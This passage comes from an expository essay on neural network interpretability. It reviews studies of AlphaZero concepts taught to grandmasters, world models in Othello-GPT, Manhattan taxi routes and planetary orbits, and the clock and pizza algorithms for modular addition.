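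It is less clear that AlphaFold2 relies on features people can't grasp. Its designers built in information about protein evolution, physical forces and geometry, so much of what it uses is human knowledge. The Foldit remark shows only that people did not yet know which concepts the earlier system had learned. Those features may be beyond us, or nobody may have found them yet. Boge is careful to say "yet" when he describes the problem.

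A network can make a successful prediction by relying on a deep regularity or on something incidental, such as a metal token in a chest X-ray, and the prediction looks the same either way. When people can recognise the feature, they can ask whether there is any reason for it to hold elsewhere. A radiologist, for example, can quickly see that the token has nothing to do with the lungs. If nobody can recognise the feature, people have to keep testing the network in new conditions, and each test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to try.

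### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people could learn a network's unfamiliar features, the Actually Smart Hans Problem would at least sometimes be temporary. Chess is a good place to test this because programs have been stronger than any person for decades and there is a huge record of games by strong human players. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could read many human chess concepts from the trained network, so what it had learned was not wholly foreign to people.

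Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that humans don't already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, and the search ranks one line of play above the others. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which is a list of numbers, one for each unit and most of them zero. Multiplying each number by its unit's activation and adding the results gives a score. They looked for directions along which the preferred line scored higher than the rejected ones at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something. For example, if three units have activations 2, 1 and 5 in the preferred line and 2, 4 and 1 in a rejected one, the list 0, 0, 1 separates the two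 lines by giving them scores of 5 and 1.

The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This still produced a large number of candidates, which they then filtered in two stages.

First, the researchers tested whether another network could learn a concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

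Second, they measured novelty. They recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and checked which set could better reconstruct the concept's direction. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always did better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The measure is reasonable, but grandmasters' games don't show everything they know. A grandmaster might know an idea well but rarely get the chance to play it, or might avoid it because it is too risky under time pressure.

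Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. The four players went from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) in the first phase and 24 of 51 (47%) in the last. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

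These results are encouraging, but the study is very small. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept, but they also describe the average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept as statistically significant, with a standard error (roughly, how far chance might have moved the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts and fell on two, and the ordinary calculation across all 13 gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, compared with about seven using the published figure.

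A bigger weakness is that the study describes no control group, such as grandmasters who studied the same number of AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions before taking the final test. Without one, we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the particular concepts and how much from getting used to the kind of move AlphaZero plays. The researchers raise this possibility, but think that players of this standard already look for surprising moves routinely. Their results with networks give some reason to take the possibility more seriously. Networks trained on a concept's positions improved more, even on random positions, than networks trained on random positions. The selected puzzles were evidently good chess lessons in general, and the grandmasters may have benefited from them in the same way.

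The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched the move AlphaZero preferred. This standard is sensible given how strong the program is, but it means the study measured whether people can learn to predict AlphaZero, not whether they win more games.

### Unfamiliar but not unintelligible

One of the puzzles illustrates what there was to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, which develops a piece and helps to control the centre, as beginners' books recommend. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it. The bishop then retreated to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. But the advanced pawn had weakened the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn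 move.

The plan is unfamiliar, but a club player can follow every part of it once someone has explained it. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, although players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain. The grandmaster was surprised that AlphaZero combined the two and gave up so much material for a long-term advantage.

Schut and colleagues extracted the concept behind the plan as a direction in the network's activations, but they admit that it is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others that illustrate the concept. Their best description, that the player exploits tactical weaknesses to reach strategic aims, would fit many chess games. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If that improvement was real, the grandmaster had started to use the concept before anyone could say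 what it was. It would not yet count as a human concept on Freiesleben's definition, which requires that someone can communicate about it effectively. It is also only partly intelligible for the purpose of checking a network, since the grandmaster could predict AlphaZero's move about half the time and could not have told an inspector when to expect a mistake.

Failing to find familiar concepts in a network is also not enough to show that it has unfamiliar ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues used probes to look for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in a different chess network. The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers, but typically between 50% and 65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". That may be right, but the probes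 show only that these concepts became harder to detect. The deeper layers might hold the same information in a form that the probes couldn't read, or they might have discarded it once it was no longer needed to choose a move.

The same network also plays at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but at close to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces while keeping the rules and most of the strategy. Much of what the network relies on therefore fails to carry over. Features that people don't recognise aren't necessarily deeper than the ones people use, and some may be more like the hospital token.

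Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and they conclude that as long as networks rely on such features, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful to the networks and meaningful to humans. Their experiment shows only that people looking at the photographs don't notice the features. People can't see infrared light either, but they understand it well enough to build thermometers that use it. If researchers could describe one of the faint patterns, measure it with a simple program and predict how a network's answer would change with it, the pattern would be intelligible even if nobody could see it in a photograph.

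An unfamiliar feature may have no description that people could learn. It might depend on thousands of pixels in a way that has no summary shorter than the network's own calculation, so people could compute it but would have no simpler rule to learn. The experiments with wrong labels cannot show how many features are like this, because the researchers could train a network on the features without identifying any of them.

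## Does accurate prediction show that a network has a consistent world model?

A game or a taxi ride unfolds in steps, and what can happen next depends on what has already happened. People who follow one usually keep track of its current state, such as where the pieces are or which corner the taxi has reached. A network that predicts the next step accurately may do the same. If so, it has a world model, which is an internal representation of a domain's states and how they change. Researchers have mostly looked for world models in networks that learn games, street maps and planetary orbits, because they know the true states in those domains.

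### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change several squares, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares where the players put their discs, without the rules or any information that the squares formed a board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It can't have done this by memorising games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when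 the researchers removed every game with one particular opening move from the training data, which took out a quarter of the possible games.

The researchers then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for similar probes on a network with random weights.

The researchers tested whether the network used this information by changing its activations until the probe's output for a single square switched to a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 such errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The edits also worked on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce,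 where remembered games would not have helped.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler way to read the same board. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was at most 75% accurate at classifying squares as black, white or empty. It was 99.6% accurate when the categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc on the network's board by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. This board is slightly unfamiliar to spectators, who think of discs as black or white, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate it.

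### A bag of heuristics

The network seems to work out this board much less tidily. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many small rules that each cover a few squares. Under one rule, if a player moves on A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also found 610 units that each respond almost only to board patterns that make one particular move legal. Some other units mainly track the move number, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

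The researchers' best guess is that the network contains only a collection of local rules, although they can't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. Several readers replied that a good algorithm might itself look like a collection of local rules. The obvious way to work out an Othello board is to replay the game, which takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to check many squares at once. A fast parallel program for any job tends to look like many unrelated local checks.

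The objection seems right about consistency. A large collection of rules can treat identical positions alike as well as a neat procedure can, provided the rules' errors cancel out. But a finding by Nanda and colleagues gives a separate reason for doubt. From about the middle of the game, the network often works out which moves are legal in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Editing the network's representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. Testing whether this mixture is consistent requires comparing what the network does after different games that reach the same position.

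### Why legal moves are weak evidence

The share of a network's predictions that are legal is a poor guide to whether it has a consistent world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A network that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 can therefore make an illegal move only when at least one column is full. Each column can contain from 0 to 1,000 discs, so all seven have room in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of the possible combinations of column heights.

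Longer continuations would expose it. Suppose column 1 holds 998 discs on one board and 999 on another, and the other columns are empty. Any single move is legal on both boards, but dropping two discs into column 1 is legal only on the first. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that any two genuinely different states of such a system have a continuation that is possible from one and not from the other, though it may be very long.

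Vafa and colleagues base two measures on this idea. *Compression* measures whether the network allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. *Distinction* measures how well the network separates two histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of the continuations separating the two states that the network also treats as separating them. Its precision is the share of the network's separations that are real. The network that ignores the board would have perfect compression, because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall would be zero. A network that treated every history as unique would score poorly on compression, even if its distinction recall were high.

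### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The researchers tried these measures on transformers that learned to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed the shortest route between each pair on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence contained the start, the destination and a list of compass directions, and the network never saw the map. The network did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all its turns followed real streets, and 97% of the routes it planned between new pairs of points were the shortest possible.

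Its compression score was 0.10, meaning that in about nine cases out of ten, it allowed different continuations after two routes that had brought the taxi to the same corner with the same destination. A network trained on random walks through the city instead of efficient routes did much better. The table also gives results for routes with detours, in which the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

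| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | 100% (rounded) | 100% (rounded) |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
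| Valid routes, detours at 50% of turns | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

The fall from 99% to 69% is worse than it looks, because one unexpected turn was apparently enough to ruin most of the trips that had one. The training routes average about 40 items each. If a trip has 40 turns and each has a 1% chance of a detour, only about a third of trips include a detour, and nearly a third of trips failed.

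This result is stranger because a probe could identify the taxi's location from the network 91% of the time, yet the network could hardly ever recover from a detour. What the network did next evidently depended on much more than the taxi's location, including how the taxi had got there.

The two measures use a somewhat arbitrary threshold, under which a turn counts as allowed if the network gives it a probability of at least 1%. A network trained only on shortest routes can be expected to give almost no probability to a legal but wasteful turn, so low distinction recall may partly reflect that training. This explains the compression results less well, since the shortest way from a given corner to a given destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the corner. It doesn't explain the detour results, because that test uses no threshold and accepts any valid route, however long.

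Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes of the random-walk network, the better of the two. The drawing contained flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. To check whether a network with the right map could have produced this drawing by making occasional random errors, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew that map too. It looked far more like Manhattan. The drawing depends on rules the researchers chose for placing streets, so it isn't a measurement, but the comparison suggests that the network's mistakes were not just random errors.

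### Does random data make a better map?

Random walks take turns that no sensible driver would, so a network that predicts them has to learn which turns exist rather than which turns are good. This plausibly explains the difference between the two networks. But the random-walk network also had 1.5 billion weights, against 89 million for the other, and nearly 40 times as much training data. A third network suggests that network size and the amount of data weren't the main cause. It was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much training data as the small one, but its training routes were only slight variations on shortest routes, and its compression score was 0.05.

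The same pattern appears in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and it kept producing nearly perfect games after detours. Their other network, trained on championship games, did poorly on both measures and failed as soon as there were detours. So there is now evidence from the original Othello-GPT's behavior, as well as its internals, that it represents the board fairly consistently.

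The evidence from chess looks less encouraging. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and tested them against an attacker. The attacker plays only legal moves, but picks whichever one leads the network to give the highest probability to some illegal reply. Against a network trained in the ordinary way on 10 million random games, the attacker forced an illegal move in 97% of games. All 24 networks broke the rules under at least one attack.

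Training on random games did not clearly help either. Against an opponent that moved at random, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, while one trained on 16 million human games did so in 11%. This difference may reflect how long the games lasted more than how well the networks knew the rules. A network that plays like a person can checkmate a random opponent early, which gives it fewer chances to make an illegal move. Another network was trained on the same human games but learned to spread its predictions evenly over all the legal moves, which would make it play aimlessly. It made an illegal move in 91% of games.

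Balogh and Jelasity also tried an attack that chose whichever move made a board probe most wrong. If illegal moves came from a mistaken internal board, this attack should have caused many of them. In all 12 networks trained on random games, it was less effective at causing them than random moves were. They conclude that the board their probes read had no causal role in most of their networks, unlike the one in Othello-GPT. This contrast may arise partly because their probes read only the final layer. Even in Othello-GPT, the board was harder to read there than slightly earlier, so the chess networks might have used a board that the probes missed.

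### Orbits without gravity

In all these tests the network does the task it was trained for, though under odd conditions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a network uses a world model when it learns something new. The history of astronomy inspired their test. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that they travel in ellipses, but it took Isaac Newton's laws to explain the ellipses and to answer other questions, such as how strong a force acts on a planet.

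They call their method an *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when its data allow several. Unlike the usual kind of probe, this one never reads activations. Their simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions, who starts at the left end and can step left, step right or stay put. The researchers first train a network to predict legal steps. They then create a task by giving each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on it, training it a little further on a few examples. They check its answers on other walks, and repeat the procedure with many random tasks. The walks "right" and "right, right, left" both end one step from the start, so a network that relies on positions should give them the same label in every task. Walks that end in different places should often get different labels.

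Networks that had learned Othello did badly on this test. A transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network's predictions depend more on the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network doesn't need to tell them apart to predict a legal one. When the researchers trained a network further to report the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still reported a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

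The planets gave the most striking result. A transformer learned from 10 million sequences of simulated positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity a prediction accounts for, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law says that this force is

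*F* = *G* × *m*₁ × *m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The network's forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and ran it on the network's predictions for five different samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. Three did not mention distance at all, and one of these was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law every time.

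A program that has to fit a formula to poor predictions will return an odd formula, and probably a different one for each sample. Finding five strange laws therefore does not show that the network stores five laws. The researchers say only that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

The test may also have been unfair because the transformer received only positions, so it may have lacked information about mass that the comparison model had. A heavy planet and a light one can follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, even though the force on the heavy one is greater. Missing masses would explain some of the error in the forces, but would hardly explain formulas in which the force does not depend on distance.

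### What does a failure after fine-tuning prove?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the network that fails the new task isn't quite the one that succeeded at the old task. The original network may not have represented the relevant state, or it may have represented it but needed more than a few new examples to learn to use that representation in the new task. Vafa and colleagues state that they study how a network learns, not what it already encodes.

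The interventions on Othello-GPT are good evidence that it uses a representation of the board to choose legal moves, while the fine-tuning experiments are good evidence that similar networks don't readily use one for anything else. Both findings can be true, but together they count against the strongest kind of consistency, in which a network relies on the same representation whatever question someone asks.

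The failure on the planets shows even less about consistency. Kepler might well have failed the force test, because a few force measurements would have given him no particular reason to guess that force falls with the square of distance. Yet his ellipses were a coherent account of where planets go. A network could fail in the same way and still have a consistent world model that isn't Newton's.

The failure matters to anyone who wants to reuse a network. Vafa and colleagues gave their Othello networks three new tasks that depended on the board, such as predicting which colour had more discs. The types of network that scored better on the inductive bias probe also learned these tasks better. The researchers compared only five types, so the correlation could easily be weaker than it appears.

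### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed, starting with how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of random numbers, which training then adjusted. Neighbouring bins therefore began as unrelated as distant ones, and the network had to learn from examples which bins were close together.

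Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had only partly learned where the bins lie in space. The best linear estimate of a bin's position from its list of numbers had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network needs a good map of space to work out distances, and needs distances to work out gravity. This suspicion is reasonable but perhaps too quick, because the same network predicted positions almost perfectly. Its later layers must have processed the bins in some usable way, and a linear estimate from its inputs can't show how.

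In a simpler experiment with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, *V*, and the number of training examples, *D*:

1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15

Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Keeping the shortfall the same with twice as many bins therefore takes more than twice as much data. Extending the lists beyond about eight numbers hardly helped.

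They then introduced three inductive biases. The first was to give the network ordinary continuous coordinates, so that nearby places were similar from the start. But this made small errors grow as the network fed its own predictions back in, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. The second was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With suitable noise, this version predicted better than the best version with bins, but it still didn't learn Newton's forces. It learned them only after the third change, which limited its input to the last two positions.

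For example, suppose the sun is at (0, 0) and a planet's last two positions were (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity, the planet would move by the same amount again and reach (1.020, 0.199). It actually reaches about (0.980, 0.199), because gravity shifts it 0.04 towards the sun during the step. A network that sees both earlier positions can easily continue the straight line, so it only has to work out the pull.

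With 100 earlier positions, the network can also find the ellipse that fits them and continue along it, without computing any force. The probes suggest that it did this. With 100 positions, they recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with only about 0.9. With two positions, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. The number of earlier positions the network was given seems to have determined whether it learned Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force.

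This is a good answer to the claim that transformers can't learn physical laws from orbits, but it doesn't show that they would have passed the original force test. In these simulations, every sun pulled with the same strength and the planet's mass played no role, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The evidence also comes from linear probes alone, with no interventions to check whether the network used the forces. Finally, Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions knowing that Newton's equation needs only two, whereas someone studying an unknown law would not know how many to allow.

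Liu and colleagues found that the networks with long memories, which fitted an ellipse to many points, predicted better than those that worked out a force from two points. Fitting many points averages out the noise, whereas a force calculated from two points is more affected by it. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that better prediction leads to deeper understanding, because an engineer who kept the network with the lowest error would have chosen one that fits Kepler's ellipses over one that calculates Newton's force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. That sounds right for a case such as a passing star pushing a planet off its ellipse, but it is still speculation.

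### Would larger or newer networks do better?

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" imply the same arrangement, so a consistent model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the eight, solving every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21. The larger of two Qwen models had the highest score, 0.53, against 0.21 for the smaller. The larger of two Llama-3 models scored 0.25, against 0.18 for the smaller.

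Larger models seem to be slightly more consistent, but better performance on the task doesn't reliably go with greater consistency. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and we can't infer from their scores how consistent the far stronger models released since then are.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They conclude that all seven learned the layout of the board, with an accuracy of up to 99%, and that the models' board features were very similar. These results make it less likely that Othello-GPT's board representation was a quirk of one small network, but they don't show that the newer models treat different move sequences alike when they lead to the same position.

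The design of a network may matter more than its size. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier step whenever it makes a prediction, so nothing forces it to condense the past into a current state. A recurrent network, an older design, has to carry everything it needs from step to step in a running summary, which encourages a compact one. In the five-position task, a recurrent network called an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating identical positions alike and 0.92 for telling different ones apart, while a transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, however, the LSTM did slightly worse than the transformer on both measures, so a running summary does not guarantee better results.

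Teoh and colleagues keep the transformer but change its training. At each step, the network's internal state and the next item in the sequence must together be enough to predict its next internal state. For a taxi, the state at one corner plus the instruction "east" would have to determine the state at the following corner. They prove that a network that met this requirement perfectly and predicted each next item perfectly would hold in its current state everything it needed to predict the future. In their experiments, such networks represented the past more compactly than ordinary transformers did. However, the proof allows the state to contain extra information, such as the whole route, so the network could still have different states for two taxis that reached the same corner by different routes.

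A record of accurate directions is good evidence about similar trips, and that may be all a passenger needs most of the time. It would not have revealed that the shortest-route network would get lost after one wrong turn, but a compression score of 0.10 would have been a warning. Changes to the data, inputs and memory can make a network more likely to learn a consistent world model, and the orbit experiments suggest that they can also determine which one it learns. But someone has to make those changes deliberately and test whether they worked, because training for lower prediction error doesn't necessarily produce the intended model.

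## What methods do networks turn out to use when researchers reverse-engineer them?

A behavioural test can show that a taxi network gets lost after one wrong turn, but not what method it was using instead of a map. To find the method, researchers have to work backwards from the network's weights and activations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. It has had its clearest successes with small networks that do arithmetic, where researchers know every right answer and can recognise many of the possible methods.

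### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer that adds modulo 113, so totals wrap round to 0 after 112. Trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, the network eventually got almost all the others right by treating numbers as angles.

The method is easier to follow modulo 7. On a dial with seven evenly spaced marks, 5 is 5/7 of a turn and 4 is 4/7 of a turn. Together they make 9/7, which is a full turn and 2/7, so the pointer stops at 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, and dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

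A network has no pointer to turn. It stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the horizontal and vertical position of a point on a circle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* × cos *y* − sin *x* × sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* × cos *y* + cos *x* × sin *y*

For 5/7 and 4/7 of a turn, the first identity gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 2/7 of a turn. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer gets the highest score, 1, because its angle to the total is zero.

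With many numbers on the circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. Modulo 113, it would score 1 and they would score 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from several circles with different spacings. The table shows how a second circle, with every angle doubled, would help with 5 + 4 modulo 7.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
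| First circle | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Second circle | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Each circle has a frequency, the number of times the inputs go round it. Nanda and colleagues found that the network stores its inputs using only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts use five of those. Five waves, one per frequency, account for 95% of the variation in the scores the network gives to every answer for every sum.

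Their interventions are stronger evidence. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with short formulas of sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change.

The explanation also let researchers watch the method develop. Like the transformer that learned to divide, this one memorised answers first, for roughly 1,400 passes through the training data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually came to rely on the circles, although its results on both old and new sums hardly changed. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

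### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this method the clock, because people use it to work out that a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end at 1. The researchers trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method.

The other method uses the point halfway between two numbers on the dial. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 4, which also add up to 4 on a clock, lies in the same direction. The numbers 6 and 10 add up to 16, which is again 4, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock. Every pair with this total has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8, so a network can find the total by finding the line. Such lines cut the circle into slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza.

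The pizza method requires a network to take an average and ignore its sign, which it can do using only the simplest kind of unit. The clock method requires it to multiply numbers that come from different inputs. Attention, the part of a transformer that uses the inputs to set how much each one counts, can do that multiplication. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from none to full, networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza method and those with more mostly learned the clock. Some may have used both.

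The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, although 5 and 11 add up to 4 and 1 and 7 add up to 8. With *w* as the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods give a possible answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

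pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. A network that uses the pizza method, unlike one that uses the clock method, should therefore be less confident about some pairs than about others with the same total.

In a network without adjustable attention, confidence depended on the distance between the inputs. When the researchers restricted the network to one circle, it got only 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at certain distances. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

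They also compared each formula with the scores this network gave when it had only one circle. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. An explanation can evidently account for that much of the variation and still be wrong about the method. Without the pizza formula for comparison, researchers might have accepted the clock formula as a decent approximation.

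Nobody adds hours by looking for midpoints, so the pizza method is unfamiliar, but people can still understand it. A reader of the last few paragraphs can predict which sums will be hard for a pizza network. They could not have predicted this from the network's accuracy, which was 100% with all its circles in place.

Many networks in the study fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, arranged their inputs in clean circles. The researchers used a strict standard, so some of the rest may have had untidy circles. Others arranged their inputs along lines or twisted curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks for later study.

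### Two explanations of the same network

Addition on a dial belongs to a larger family of tasks. Mathematicians call a set of operations a group if doing one after another always gives another operation in the set, and if every operation can be undone. Turns of a dial form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. A network can learn to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle with the same effect as doing both.

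In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a matrix so that multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for two shuffles, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the shuffle whose matrix matches the product. If the operations are turns of a dial instead of shuffles, this procedure becomes the clock.

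Their evidence resembled the evidence for the clock. In their main network, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. The researchers could recover the matrices of the combined shuffles from the activations almost exactly. Removing the main part of the activations that carried these matrices ruined the network's performance, while removing other parts did no harm.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on the same task but found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. Instead, the units seemed to detect simple facts about the result, such as whether the card that started fifth ends up first.

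A unit can answer this question by adding two numbers. The first shuffle moves the fifth card to some place, and the unit receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on which place that is. The second shuffle moves a card from some place to the front, and for the same five places the unit receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The two numbers cancel exactly when the places match, which is when the fifth card ends up first. There are 25 questions of this kind, one for each card and each final place, and the answers identify any shuffle. (Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that put a given card in a given place a coset. The networks also used cosets of less obvious kinds.)

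The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's scores because both can produce the same pattern. With the matrices that mattered most in the main network, the score of a possible answer rises with the number of cards it puts in the right place. In the simplest version of the coset account, a possible answer scores a point for every coset that contains both it and the true answer, and this total also equals the number of cards in the right place.

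The coset and matrix accounts make different predictions about the network's internals. The coset account predicts that the numbers reaching a unit will take only a few distinct values, and Stander and colleagues found this concentration to some degree in over 99% of units. It also predicts that units that deal with the same coset will influence the answer in similar ways. The correlation between such units was 0.81 on average. It was about zero between units that dealt with different cosets of a related kind, though the matrix account would often group those units together.

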